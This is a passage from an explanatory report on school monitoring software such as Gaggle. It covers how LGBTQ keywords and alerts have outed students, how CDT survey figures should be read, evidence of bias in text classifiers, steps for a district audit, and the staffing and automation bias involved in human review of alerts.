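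Whenever base rates differ between two groups, software that makes any false alarms cannot have the same recall, false-positive rate and precision for both. A district therefore has to decide which measure it cares about before it looks at the results. If it is worried about harmless students getting into trouble, that measure is the false-positive rate.

### "Gay" and "lesbian" as keywords

Gaggle's software used to look for the words "gay" and "lesbian". *Hidden Harms*, a briefing from the Center for Democracy and Technology, reports that the stated purpose of singling out LGBTQ students in online monitoring was to keep them safe. Gaggle similarly defended its service in general in its letter to the senators, saying it believed that students in protected classes, a legal term that covers groups such as racial minorities, benefited most because monitoring prevents bullying and harassment.

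There was some reason to search for "gay", since bullies use it as an insult, but a keyword search would flag the word in a diary entry too. The word is also a poor sign of suicide risk, even though LGBTQ students are at higher risk as a group. In the invented district, a keyword that picked out every LGBTQ student and nobody else would flag 80 students at risk and 1,920 who were not. Its precision would be 4%, and the result would mainly be a list of the district's LGBTQ students.

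Administrators in Minneapolis told families, without giving the context, that Gaggle had flagged their children's work for mentioning suicide, "gay" and "lesbian", according to Privacy International's *School monitoring software flags LGBTQ+ content as "pornographic"*, which summarises reporting by the education news site The 74.

Gaggle has since dropped the words, citing greater acceptance of queer students in schools, according to Downes in *Gaggle Drops LGBTQ Keywords from Student Surveillance Tool Following Bias Concerns*. That reason is odd if the words were meant to find students in danger, because it concerns how schools treat LGBTQ students rather than whether the words worked. *AI and a company help Cajon Valley surveil students*, a news article on Gaggle's own website, also reports the change and adds that "transgender" had been flagged. EFF, the digital-rights group that analyzed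 GoGuardian's records, reported in 2023 that GoGuardian had removed LGBTQ terms too. There is no sign that either company has restored the terms, but the evidence that they removed them comes mostly from the companies themselves.

Removing words like "gay" from a keyword list solves only part of the problem. EFF found that monitoring tools still commonly flagged resources for LGBTQ students because they contained words like "sex" or "breasts". A classifier trained on old decisions may also have learned to associate "gay" with trouble, and editing the list doesn't change that.

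### How an alert outs a student

An alert can out a student even if the flagged sentence has nothing to do with sexuality, because the school also receives some of the surrounding text, along with the student's name. That context helps reviewers avoid false alarms, but it can also contain things the student has told nobody.

In Vancouver, Washington, Bryan and Lurye found at least six students whom alerts had potentially outed to school officials. The students had written about being gay or transgender or about struggling with gender dysphoria, distress over a mismatch between one's body and sense of gender. One gay teenager had written about homophobic parents in an online diary. A counsellor there said the district contacted parents immediately in about half of cases. Such a call could be dangerous for a student like this teenager if it mentioned the diary.

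The figure of six comes from the screenshots Gaggle had saved, so it includes only students whose writing made the matter obvious. It doesn't show whether anyone's family or classmates found out. The reporters could read the screenshots because the district had sent them links that needed no password, in reply to a records request covering almost 3,500 documents. Gaggle now requires a login after 72 hours. It says the links must stay open until then so that school contacts can respond quickly at night.

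Durham, North Carolina, stopped using Gaggle partly because of the risk of outing students. The district began a pilot in 2021, and most staff who answered its surveys found the software helpful. An LGBTQ advocate then told the school board that a self-harm alert had led to a student being outed to an unsupportive family. A student described a separate case, in which a teacher had promised that an assignment on mental health would be confidential, but Gaggle alerted officials to what a classmate disclosed in it. The student said that nobody in the class, including the teacher, knew about the pilot. In 2023 the board decided that the software wasn't worth the risk of outing students or damaging their relationships with adults, and voted to stop using it. Both cases were individual accounts, and the district had no estimate of how common they were. The self-harm alert may well have been correct,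 in which case a more accurate classifier would not have prevented the outing.

Mark Keierleber, a reporter for The 74, obtained 1,300 Gaggle incident reports from Minneapolis covering the first six months of the pandemic. One described a similar case, in which a 13-year-old transgender boy had written about his mental health in a class assignment, according to the Online Journalism Awards' *The Spy Tech That Followed Kids Home*. The assignment reached the district's security staff, which made his distress worse. YR Media's *Minneapolis Schools To End Controversial Online Surveillance Tool* (2022) reported that Minneapolis had announced it would stop using Gaggle from July 2022.

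Monitoring can put a student at risk even if the student writes nothing. *Beyond the Screen* (Thakur, Grant-Chapman and Laird, 2023) reports on CDT's interviews with 20 parents. One parent described how their son and some friends received an unsolicited email containing gay pornography. The software flagged it, the school investigated, and other students somehow heard about the investigation and learned that the boy was gay. Another parent's son became withdrawn after the school questioned him about searches for LGBTQ content. CDT chose parents whose children had already experienced consequences from monitoring, so the interviews are good evidence of how harm happens but can't be used to estimate how common it is.

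### What the CDT surveys measured

In CDT's 2022 survey, 29% of LGBTQ students reported that they *or someone they knew* had been outed by monitoring software. This is the most quoted figure on outing, but it is misquoted as the share of LGBTQ students who were outed themselves. Education Week (2022), using similar wording, gives a figure of 13% for all students at schools with monitoring.

CDT has repeated the survey each year. For the following wave, PinkNews' *AI in schools puts LGBTQ+ students at risk, new study reveals* (2023) again gives 29%, which may be the earlier number repeated. For the wave after that, Laird, Dwyer and Woelfel's *Out of Step* (2025) reports 18% for LGBTQ students and 10% for others. For the newest wave, Laird, Dwyer and Quay-de la Vallee's *Hand in Hand* (2025) describes outing as still a significant issue but no more common than the year before.

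| School year | Students surveyed | Students reporting an outing of themselves or someone they know |
|---|---|---|
| 2021–22 | Not given in CDT's briefing | 29% of LGBTQ students |
| 2022–23 | 1,029 | 29% of LGBTQ students, possibly carried over |
| 2023–24 | 1,316, including 296 LGBTQ and 816 other students at monitored schools | 18% of LGBTQ students, 10% of others |
| 2024–25 | 1,030, including 236 LGBTQ students | No increase on 2023–24 |

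The surveys are better than most evidence on this subject. CDT used online samples of students in grades 9 to 12, set quotas to make them nationally representative and weighted the results. In the 2023–24 wave, the gap of eight percentage points between LGBTQ and other students is probably not due to chance. With groups of 296 and 816, a simple calculation gives a range of 3 to 13 points, which would be slightly wider after allowing for the weighting.

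The question counts everyone who knows of an outing, so one outing that a whole school hears about can produce hundreds of "yes" answers. Suppose that monitoring has outed 2% of LGBTQ students, that a typical LGBTQ student knows nine other LGBTQ students, and that a typical non-LGBTQ student knows five. If outings are spread at random, an LGBTQ student has a 1 − 0.98^10, or 18%, chance of being able to report at least one, counting their own. For a non-LGBTQ student, the chance is 1 − 0.98^5, or about 10%. Under these assumptions, a true rate of 2% would produce almost exactly the 2023–24 results. The true rate could be higher or lower, depending on how many people students know and how fast news spreads. Students may also be wrong about whether software caused the outing.

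Even 2% would be a lot of children. CDT could measure the rate directly by asking students about themselves and about people they know in separate questions.

CDT's questions about attitudes don't have this problem, because each student answers for themselves. In the 2022 survey, 55% of LGBTQ students were comfortable with a school counsellor seeing monitoring data, compared with 71% of others. Only 16% were comfortable with software that scanned their emails, documents and chats, compared with 43% of others. Seven in ten LGBTQ students agreed that nobody should share monitoring information that reveals a student's gender identity or sexual orientation. These answers suggest that LGBTQ students expect a flag to do them more harm, however often outing actually happens.

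### Whether extra attention protects LGBTQ students

Gaggle argues that LGBTQ students have the most to gain from monitoring. They are at higher risk of suicide, so a system that finds students in danger should find more of them. In Youth Today's *How the rise of school surveillance software affects LGBTQ students*, the company said its software had helped save 1,562 students who were planning or attempting suicide in one school year. It also cited a white paper it had sponsored, in which 85% of educators said that monitoring helps reduce harassment of LGBTQ students. Some parents interviewed by Thakur and colleagues support the point about harassment. Monitoring had picked up bullying that included outing LGBTQ students, and parents of bullied children appreciated the software but had doubts about how schools handled the cases.

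Critics reply that many LGBTQ teenagers look for help online because they can't find it at home, and monitoring makes that riskier. Chris Wood, who runs the nonprofit LGBTQ Tech, told Youth Today that the technology could have been a lifesaver for students exploring their identity but that schools were doing "quite the opposite". The Trevor Project, whose research Gaggle cites, sided with the critics in 2022 when it returned a $25,000 donation from Gaggle over the software's "role in negatively impacting LGBTQ students". It did so a few hours after Keierleber (2022) reported on the gift in *Trevor Project to Refund Donation From Student Surveillance Company*.

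A higher base rate is a good reason to want high recall for LGBTQ students who write about suicide, and the software can reasonably flag them more often if the extra flags are correct. But this argument doesn't justify treating identity as a warning sign. It also holds only if correct flags lead to help, which depends mostly on whom the school tells and what it tells them. Gaggle has little control over either. The 85% figure doesn't settle the matter because it measures the opinions of educators, who may never learn that an alert has outed someone.

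### Are students of colour "far more likely" to be flagged?

Senators Warren and Markey published a report on student surveillance in 2022, after writing to several monitoring companies. According to Youth Today, the report stated that students from minority or marginalised communities, including students of colour, "are far more likely to be flagged". Campaigners and journalists have made similar claims since. EFF, for example, says monitoring has a greater negative impact on Black, Hispanic and low-income students and those with learning differences.

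The senators asked Gaggle to break down its flags by race and LGBTQ status, but Gaggle answered that it had no data on students' race, ethnicity or sexual orientation. The report relied instead on research showing that algorithms are more likely to treat the language of people of colour and LGBTQ students as a problem.

The best-known research of this kind is about toxicity classifiers, which websites use to find abusive comments. Dixon and colleagues, in *Measuring and Mitigating Unintended Bias in Text Classification* (2018), examined a classifier trained on comments from Wikipedia's discussion pages. The word "gay" appeared in about 3% of the toxic comments in the training data but 0.5% of all comments, and the classifier learned to give high toxicity scores to harmless sentences containing the word. Sap and colleagues, in *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection* (2019), found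 that classifiers were up to twice as likely to label a tweet offensive if it was in African American English. Part of the problem came from the people who had labelled the training data. Labellers were less likely to call a tweet offensive when the researchers told them which dialect it was probably written in.

These studies give good reason to suspect that school software has the same fault, but they don't show that it does, because they tested older classifiers on a different task, with no human reviewers to discard mistakes. Nobody seems to have published flag rates by race, let alone false-positive rates, for a monitoring system that schools use. Lawrence, for example, had no bias audit to release. The claim "far more likely to be flagged" is therefore plausible, but people repeat it as if it had been measured.

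CDT's surveys are the closest evidence on whether some groups are flagged more, but they don't measure flagging rates. In the 2023–24 wave, 42% of Black students and 28% of white students said that their school was more likely to block or filter content about students of colour. These figures reflect students' perceptions of web filters.

Newer tests suggest that language models still have this problem, though in a different form. Omar and colleagues, in *Sociodemographic biases in medical decision making by large language models* (2025), gave nine models 1,000 emergency-department cases and varied only the description of the patient's identity. For some cases labelled as LGBTQ, models recommended mental health assessments six to seven times more often than was clinically indicated. This is much the same mistake as a keyword list makes when it includes "gay", although the models understand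 text far better. Bouguettaya and colleagues, in *Racial bias in AI-mediated psychiatric diagnosis and treatment* (2025), tested four models on ten psychiatric cases. The diagnoses showed little racial bias, but the models often proposed worse treatment when the case stated or implied that the patient was African American.

Software could also miss students of colour more often, a risk that critics of over-flagging rarely discuss. In *Key language markers of depression on social media depend on race* (2024), Rai and colleagues compared Black and white Americans' social media posts with their own reports of depression. White people with more severe depression used "I" more often, but Black people with more severe depression did not. Models that predicted depression fairly well from white people's language did poorly on Black people's, even when trained only on Black people's posts. A school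 system with the same weakness could flag Black and white students at equal rates and still overlook more Black students in danger.

None of these studies used students' messages, and the models in the 2025 tests are no longer the newest, but the studies show what an audit should look for.

### Disability, income and the school laptop

The evidence on disability concerns what happens after a flag. In the 2023–24 survey, students with a disability plan were more likely than others to get into trouble for how they reacted when staff confronted them (33% against 27%). Education Week (2023) reported that special education teachers, and teachers at schools receiving Title I money (federal funding for schools with many low-income students), were more likely to know of a student the police had contacted because of monitoring. This could mean that flags have worse consequences for these students,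 that the software flags more of them, or both, but surveys of this sort can't show which.

Lower-income students can be flagged more often even if the classifier is unbiased, because they are more likely to rely on school computers. A student with her own laptop can look up a worrying question on a private account, but a student whose only computer belongs to the school has to type it where the software monitors her. In CDT's 2021 survey, 71% of teachers reported monitoring on school-issued devices and 16% on personal ones, according to THE Journal's *Student Device Monitoring a Threat to LGBTQI+ Students, Student Expression* (2021). In the newest wave, the figures were 90% and 29% of teachers at schools with monitoring.

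The effect can be large. At the false-positive rate of one in 20,000 used earlier, a student who writes 2,000 harmless items a year, all on her school account, has nearly a 10% chance of at least one false flag. A classmate who writes the same amount but only 500 items on her school account has a chance of about 2.5%. The software treats each item the same way, but it is about four times as likely to wrongly flag the first student. Because it scans more of her writing, it is also more likely to detect a real danger in her life, so she gets more of any benefit monitoring has.

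Much of this extra exposure happens at home. In the Minneapolis records, only 25% of incidents reached district officials on school days between 8 a.m. and 4 p.m. Gaggle, however, reported that about two-thirds of its alerts fall between 8 a.m. and 5 p.m. The company didn't say whether its figure excluded weekends and holidays, and the Minneapolis reports came from a period of closed schools and a summer break, which probably explains much of the gap.

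Students who own a computer can't always avoid monitoring, because some districts require them to use district machines. In Owasso, Oklahoma, a father with privacy concerns asked whether his daughter could bring her own laptop to school, and the district refused. A family that can afford a computer can still give a child a private place to write in the evening.

### Why a vendor cannot see its own disparities

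When the senators asked about bias, Gaggle answered that its algorithm and its labellers work on anonymous text. Gaggle said they have no information about a student's race, income or sexual orientation, so they can't treat anyone differently because of it.

This protects against one kind of bias, in which a reviewer sees a name and jumps to a conclusion. But the text often carries the same information. A student who writes in African American English or mentions having two mothers has revealed something about herself or her family, and software can react to it without being told what group she belongs to. Because Gaggle removed the demographic data, it also can't check whether this is happening. It acknowledged to the senators that it can't track how flags are distributed across protected classes.

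Instead, the company offered the reassurance that supervisors regularly review alerts for accuracy and bias, and that in 12 years it had received no complaints that its monitoring had led to discrimination. The supervisors can spot a decision that looks unfair in itself, but not a pattern across groups they can't identify. The absence of complaints proves very little, because a wrongly flagged student can't know how the software treated a classmate who wrote something similar.

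The training process may make the problem worse. Gaggle said a typical training set contained 45 million items that its own reviewers had labelled as concerning or not relevant. It tested each new model on another 25 million labelled items and produced an updated model every four to eight weeks.

Suppose reviewers wrongly mark 10% of harmless messages about being gay as concerning, but only 2% of other harmless messages. A classifier trained on these labels will learn to rate messages about being gay as more concerning. If the same reviewers label the test items, the test contains the same mistakes, so the classifier's repetitions of them are scored as correct. The classifier then helps decide which messages reviewers see next. If their decisions on those messages go into the next training set, the error can persist through repeated updates while the measured accuracy stays high.

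Schools could interrupt this by telling the vendor which alerts were wrong. But Gaggle told the senators that schools don't share information about specific students with the company. Schools' judgments would also be an imperfect correction, since a principal can share the reviewers' prejudices.

### The steps of an audit

A district is better placed than its vendor to do the audit, because it already holds records of race, disability and eligibility for free meals. Schools mostly don't record sexual orientation, and they shouldn't start doing so for this purpose, because a list of LGBTQ students would itself be a serious risk. The audit has to find other ways to test whether LGBTQ students are flagged more.

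1. **Fix the unit, the stage and the measure.** The district decides whether it is counting students or messages, and whether it is counting the algorithm's flags, the alerts that reviewers pass on or the cases in which staff act. Ideally it follows the same cases through every stage, because reviewers might remove a disparity that the algorithm created, or add one. It also decides in advance how large a gap would make it change the settings or drop the product.

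2. **Calculate flag rates by group.** A member of staff matches the alert log to enrolment records, inside the district's own systems, and counts each student once. The district should also calculate alerts per thousand items scanned. If poorer students have more alerts per student but not per item, the likely cause is their reliance on school accounts.

3. **Judge the alerts again.** Readers from outside the vendor label a sample of alerts from each group without seeing the student's name or group. At least some of them should know the dialects and slang that students use. Since nearly all students are in no danger, dividing the number of wrongly flagged students by the size of the group gives a good estimate of its false-positive rate, without anyone having to read unflagged writing.

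4. **Look for missed cases.** This does mean reading some unflagged writing, or checking students known to have been in danger, with results for each group. A single district will often have too few cases to compare, but several that use the same product could combine their results.

5. **Test matched messages.** On a test account, auditors enter pairs of messages that differ only in dialect or in a detail such as "my girlfriend" and "my boyfriend". They include harmless messages and serious ones, to look for false alarms and misses. This is the safest way to test for bias against LGBTQ students because it needs no information about any real student. It does need the district's consent. Lawrence told its student journalists to stop when they tried something simpler.

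6. **Follow the consequences.** For alerts of the same severity, the district compares how often each group faced discipline, a call to parents or contact with the police. It also counts how many alerts contained information about sexuality or gender identity and who received it. An anonymous survey can ask students whether an alert has ever outed them personally.

7. **Allow for chance, and repeat.** In a group of 60 students with a false-positive rate of 5%, three wrong flags are expected, but six or more would occur by luck about 8% of the time. Small groups need several years of data or several districts. The audit also goes out of date quickly. At the pace Gaggle described, a vendor will have replaced its model at least six times within a year, so the district should rerun the matched messages after each major update.

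## Staffing the human review

Each flag takes time to review, so a lower threshold takes up more of the limited time of the vendor's reviewers, and then of the school's staff. When there are too many flags, reviewers rush or fall behind, and either can undo the benefit of flagging more students.

### The vendor's reviewers

Keierleber (2022), in *Meet the gatekeepers of students' private lives*, interviewed eight former Gaggle content moderators. They described pressure to review 300 items an hour, or one every 12 seconds. As many as 600 contractors did this first round of review at any one time, hundreds of them for $10 an hour. Only about two dozen moderators were employees, with benefits and several weeks of training. The contractors described their training as a slideshow and an online quiz. None of the contractors Keierleber interviewed had worked in school safety or mental health before.

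Most of what the moderators read was harmless. Conor Scott, who moderated while at college, estimated that 99% was, and mentioned pictures of sunsets and essays about the Second World War. Others remembered papers on *To Kill a Mockingbird* and a lot of spam. Megan Waskiewicz, who admitted she was "sort of half-assing it", sometimes worked from the bleachers during her child's basketball games.

Twelve seconds per item is an average, and many items take less. If reviewers dismiss nine items in ten after five seconds each, they can spend 75 seconds on the tenth. One contractor told Keierleber that he was glad of trivial items for this reason, but he still found the pace too fast for long, emotional chats between students. At 250 words a minute, a reviewer can read about 300 words in 75 seconds. A better algorithm might not help, because it would probably remove the trivial items first and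 leave reviewers with harder items and the same quota.

Gaggle's chief executive, Jeff Patterson, replied that some people need more time to decide and may not be right for the job, while others have no problem with the pace. A spokeswoman called the contractors the "very, very first pass" and said the work doesn't really need training because they pass along anything doubtful. That is a fair defence when a contractor flags a harmless essay, since a trained employee can still dismiss it, but the second reviewer never sees a suicide note that a contractor has dismissed.

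The employees had complaints too. Molly McElligott, who worked on the safety team for five months in 2021, recalled that someone at Gaggle called her overdramatic about a possible inappropriate relationship between a child and an adult. But she had also found a student's suicide note, and several of the eight believed their work had protected children.

Former moderators may be unhappier than those who stayed, but Gaggle's recruitment notices support their accounts of pace and pay. *EXTRA CASH* (Durst, 2023) reproduced a notice that asked moderators to review at least 275 items an hour for about $10 an hour. *Remote Content Reviewer* (Durst, 2024) reported that pay had risen to $15 an hour by August 2024, and that Gaggle now wanted experience in education, crisis management or a related field. The notice no longer gave an hourly quota, but Gaggle still expected contractors to meet "metrics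 provided by Gaggle". Contractors still had no benefits, and Gaggle could end their contracts at any time.

Gaggle now says that its safety team includes social workers and therapists, and that the team's employees complete rigorous training. The training claim may not cover first-pass reviewers, since the 2024 notice specifies that contractors are not employees. An undated Gaggle article still describes hundreds of representatives who look at flags before a core group of trained professionals does. It also gives a response time of around 15 minutes for the most serious incidents, which would be hard to achieve without a large staff working around the clock.

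*Unlocking Student Safety* (McIntosh-Goldman, 2025), an article for Gaggle, reports that these reviewers sent alerts for less than 3% of what the AI flagged, or 40 times fewer alerts than with AI alone. This comparison favors Gaggle, because a company without reviewers would probably set a higher threshold instead of sending schools every flag. It also doesn't show how many of the discarded flags were real cases.

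### The school's own staff

The school district in Lawrence, Kansas, was overwhelmed when Gaggle's software went live in November 2023, although Gaggle's reviewers screened alerts first. The Lawrence Journal-World reported that the district had held a day of training a week earlier. Administrators attended, but mental health staff did not, even though some of them were on the contact lists. According to board member Ronald Gordon-Ross, the mental health staff started getting notifications and "had no idea what they were or what to do with them".

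Many alerts came outside working hours. Superintendent Anthony Lewis apologised to the administrators and mental health staff affected, and said some notifications could wait until the next workday.

Even staff who understood an alert could not always act on it. Kansas law requires schools to get a parent's consent before giving a student a mental health evaluation. Gordon-Ross said that when an alert concerned possible suicidal thoughts, the mental health teams could not do much until they had talked to the parents, a delay that a faster algorithm or a better threshold would not have shortened.

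The school board had little chance to spot these problems because it approved Gaggle on its consent agenda, a list of routine items that it usually passes in a single vote without discussion. Gordon-Ross, a software developer who strongly supported Gaggle, said afterwards that it should never have been on that list. The district has since replaced Gaggle with ManagedMethods. According to the Lawrence Journal-World's *School district replaces Gaggle with new monitoring software without board vote*, a district-level team is managing alerts during the rollout, so the people responsible for them at least know that it is their job.

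Few American schools have staff to spare for this. The American School Counselor Association (ASCA, 2026) put the national ratio at 371 students per counsellor in 2024–25, the lowest since its records began in 1986 but still above the 250 it recommends. High schools meet the recommendation, with an estimated 195 to 224 students per counsellor, but the estimate for elementary and middle schools is 571 to 694. Younger children may be a growing part of the work, since Gaggle advertises a 41% increase in suicide and self-harm incidents among elementary school students, though it doesn't give the underlying numbers.

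Gaggle's overall rate is roughly one alert a year for every 17 students. At that rate, a counsellor with 371 students would get about 22 alerts a year, or one every eight school days, which sounds manageable. GoGuardian reported 4.6 alerts per student for its Admin product in 2020. At that rate, the same counsellor would get about 1,700, or more than nine every school day. A counsellor couldn't be expected to deal with all of those, and many were probably never meant for counsellors. The number of counsellors a district needs therefore depends on which alerts it sends them.

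In January 2026, Gaggle launched AfterHours, a paid service in which its own team assesses urgent alerts while schools are closed (Gaggle, 2026). If a student seems to be in immediate danger, a Gaggle crisis counsellor contacts the parents, and school staff find out on the next school day. This frees staff from handling urgent alerts in the evenings, but the person who calls the family will usually know much less about the student than a school counsellor would.

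### How much time a threshold uses

The time needed for review is the number of flags multiplied by the time spent on each.

reviewer hours = flags × minutes per flag / 60

Lawrence's old keyword filter made 546,572 detections in about four weeks. Reviewing them at 12 seconds each would have taken about 1,800 hours, or full-time work for 11 people. At one minute each, the work would have required 57 people. Gaggle produced only 188 alerts in the same weeks, but each one needed more time. If an alert takes half an hour, including a talk with the student and a note for the record, all 188 take 94 hours, or more than half of one person's working time over the four weeks.

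The next table uses the same invented district of 10,000 students, 100 of whom are at acute risk, and assumes that staff spend half an hour on each flagged student. The last row shows how long they could spend on each one if they had only 300 hours in total.

| | Low threshold | Middle threshold | High threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Students flagged | 2,077 | 585 | 159 |
| Of these, in danger | 97 | 90 | 60 |
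| Staff hours at 30 minutes each | about 1,040 | about 290 | about 80 |
| Minutes per student with 300 hours | 9 | 31 | 113 |

Lowering the threshold from high to middle takes about seven extra hours of staff time for each additional student in danger whom the software flags. Lowering it from middle to low takes about 107. If the district makes the second change without adding staff, it may help fewer students. Suppose staff recognise every real case when they have 31 minutes per student, but wrongly dismiss one in ten when they have nine. Of the 97 students in danger whom the software flags at the low threshold, 87 would get help, compared with 90 at the middle threshold.

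When the number of alerts arriving each day (*a*) exceeds the number staff can handle (*c*), the backlog after *t* days is (*a* − *c*) × *t*. A school that gets seven alerts a day and can handle six has 20 waiting after 20 school days, and a new alert waits more than three days for review. By the end of a 180-day school year, 180 are waiting and the delay is 30 school days. In practice, staff would probably start skimming alerts long before then.

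Delays begin before alerts exceed counsellors' capacity, because alerts come in clusters. In the standard model of a queue with one server, random arrivals and varying handling times, the average wait is the handling time multiplied by *u* / (1 − *u*), where *u* is the share of time the server is busy. If an alert takes 30 minutes on average, the average wait is 30 minutes for a counsellor who is busy half the time, 4.5 hours for one who is busy 90% of the time, and 9.5 hours at 95%. A district that plans to keep its counsellors fully occupied should therefore expect long delays.

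Reviewing urgent alerts first helps with the worst cases but makes everyone else wait longer, including students in Gaggle's middle alert level who wrote about suicidal thoughts.

Vendors face the same arithmetic, and Patterson defended the use of contractors as one of the trade-offs that keep the service affordable for districts. If the 360,391 alerts Gaggle sent in 2020–21 were one-fortieth of what its AI flagged, as McIntosh-Goldman's later figure suggests, reviewers had about 14 million items to read. If only 1% of flags became alerts, which is closer to Scott's impression, they had about 36 million. At $10 an hour, spending a full minute on each item would have cost between $2.4 million and $6 million in pay, or between 48 cents and $1.20 for each of the roughly 5 million students Gaggle then monitored. Spending 12 seconds on each would have cost about a fifth as much. Supervision and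 training would have added to these figures. Five times as much reading time would have been a noticeable expense, but hardly an impossible one, for a service that typically charged just under $6 per student.

### Whether reviewers correct the software

Even a reviewer with enough time may show automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on automated output and discount evidence against it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* concludes that this bias persists with newer AI tools, and that its size seems to depend on the task, the interface and how accountable people are for the result.

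The effect can be large among experts. *Augmentation or erosion*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced readers rated 80% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct and 20% when it was wrong. For very experienced readers, the figures were 82% and 46%. The researchers made up the suggestions and chose the error rate, so these figures don't show how often a real product misleads radiologists.

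Training in AI does not seem to solve this. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial in Pakistan with 44 doctors who had completed a 20-hour course that covered how to evaluate AI output critically. Each doctor diagnosed six written cases and could consult suggestions from GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024. Doctors whose suggestions had no planted errors scored 85% on average, while those whose suggestions had planted errors in three of the six cases scored 73%. About 70% of the doctors in both groups chose to consult the AI, according to NEJM Clinician.

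Some researchers think studies exaggerate automation bias by using people who don't care about the task. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found the bias and four that did not. Most of the nine used online workers with no stake in the result, or experts doing tasks unlike their own. The evidence for bias was much weaker when experts did realistic tasks. The bias found in radiologists and doctors is hard to reconcile with this explanation. Still, the explanation is worrying for schools, because a contractor on $10 an hour with a quota has more in common with an online worker than with a radiologist.

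In the experiment closest to a moderator's job, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025, *Bias in the Loop*) asked 2,784 online workers to check greenhouse gas emissions figures that an AI had supposedly extracted from company reports. The researchers had written the figures themselves and knew which were wrong. When workers had to supply the right figure for each one they rejected, they let more errors through, but they also rejected fewer correct figures, so overall accuracy didn't fall. A bonus for the most accurate tenth made no meaningful difference, although it was only 75 pence.

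Two other results seem more useful for choosing and training reviewers. Workers who were sceptical of AI were more accurate because they missed fewer errors. Workers also caught 82% of errors such as swapped digits, but only 31% of those that required understanding the rules for what counts. A Gaggle moderator can see at once that a sunset is harmless, but deciding whether a conversation with an adult is grooming is much more like catching the second kind of error.

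These findings apply differently to different reviewers. A principal who gets a few alerts, each already checked by the vendor, may trust them too much and treat a short story as a threat. A first-pass moderator sees so many harmless flags that the greater danger is probably dismissing a real case.

Psychologists have studied this second danger mostly with visual searches. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* describes an experiment by Wolfe and colleagues in which people missed 7% of targets when half the images contained one, but 30% when only 1% did. Radiologists and airport screeners show the effect too. Nobody seems to have tested it on people who read students' messages, and text may be different. But at 1% to 3%, real cases are about as rare for Gaggle's moderators as the rarer targets were in that experiment.

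Hospitals have a related problem called alarm fatigue, in which staff exposed to too many alarms respond slowly or not at all. *Exploring alarm fatigue among clinical nurses through a human factors engineering framework* cites about 820 alarms per patient per day in adult intensive care, more than 80% of which need no action. In one study covered by *The Impact of Frequent Alarm Exposure on Intensive Care Nurses*, 93% of nurses reported that alarm fatigue led to silencing or ignoring alarms.

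Fatigue seems to depend on the share of pointless alarms as well as the total. *AF among Nurses Working in Neonatal and Paediatric Intensive Care Units* found an average fatigue score of 27.6 among nurses who reported that fewer than 30% of alarms needed no action, and 35.4 among those who put the share above 70%. Tired nurses may also remember more alarms as pointless, so this doesn't prove that pointless alarms caused the fatigue. In Lawrence, officials judged almost two-thirds of alerts to be non-issues, which would put the district near the upper end of that range. But a principal gets far fewer alerts than an intensive care nurse and can reread an email later.

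### What a useful reviewer needs

Reviewers need enough time for difficult items, which an hourly quota doesn't guarantee. A vendor could keep a fast first pass for obvious cases and exclude long conversations from the quota. In the experiment by Beck and colleagues, people who spent longer on the task were more accurate and missed fewer errors, though they also rejected more correct suggestions. People who choose to take their time may be more careful anyway, so this is only weak evidence that a slower pace would help.

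Reviewers also need context. Gaggle's spokeswoman told Keierleber that contractors saw only small snippets of text, although former contractors described reading long chat logs. Showing only a snippet protects privacy, but it may not be enough to tell a joke from a threat. A sensible compromise is to let the first reviewer open more of the conversation when it would change the decision, and to record each time they do. Context that only the school has, such as whether a student already sees a therapist, has to come in at the next stage.

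It is hard to give reviewers real authority to dismiss alerts when they fear punishment for a mistake. Waskiewicz knew she could lose her job for misjudging an item. A reviewer in that position has good reason to forward anything doubtful and let somebody else take the blame, as does a principal who fears having ignored a warning. Written criteria help, as does a rule that a reasonable, documented dismissal is not misconduct even if it proves wrong. Reviewers also need a way to appeal when a manager overrules their concern, as McElligott's experience shows.

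Reviewers can't learn which of their judgments were right unless they hear what happened after an alert. Schools don't report back to Gaggle on specific students, but they could send a code for each alert, such as "real concern", "harmless" or "already known", without any details about the student.

The form of feedback can affect how readily reviewers report rare cases. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) describes several studies in which people became more reluctant to report rare targets when they received feedback on every case. Nearly all the feedback confirmed that there had been nothing to find, which probably taught them to expect nothing. In another study it describes, exaggerated feedback about misses in a mammogram task made people too ready to report targets. A regular summary that accurately reports both missed cases and false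 alarms seems safer than feedback on every case.

Planted test cases are the most practical way to find out what reviewers miss. Airports in many countries already use them, projecting images of weapons onto X-rays of real bags and telling the screener afterwards that it was a test. Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, tested whether such cases also improve performance. They asked 102 students to look for a T among L-like shapes, with a T in only 10% of the real trials. Adding 50 trials that contained a planted T and gave feedback helped the students find more of the real ones, without a significant rise in false alarms. The benefit was greatest for targets that resembled the planted ones, so a vendor that plants only suicide notes shouldn't expect its reviewers to get better at spotting abuse.

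Other evidence is less encouraging. According to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*, of several remedies tried in an earlier set of experiments, only bursts of frequent targets with feedback worked, and they increased false alarms. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that planted cases did not improve sensitivity over having two people screen the same images. Gaggle's second reviewer sees only what the first passes on, so this second review is not a substitute for double screening. A vendor could get closer by having a second person read a random sample of the items the first dismissed.

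Planted cases measure how good reviewers are, even if they don't make reviewers better. A contractor who works ten hours a week at 300 items an hour reads 3,000 items, and if 30 of these are planted, they take about six minutes. A reviewer who misses six of the 30 has an estimated miss rate of 20%, with a 95% range of roughly 8% to 39%, which a few weeks of results would narrow. If the software flags 90% of real cases and reviewers miss 20% of those, the system finds only 72% of real cases. The planted messages should look like real student writing, cover every kind of danger the system is supposed to detect, and carry a hidden marker so that none of them triggers a call to a school.

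## Deciding what follows an alert

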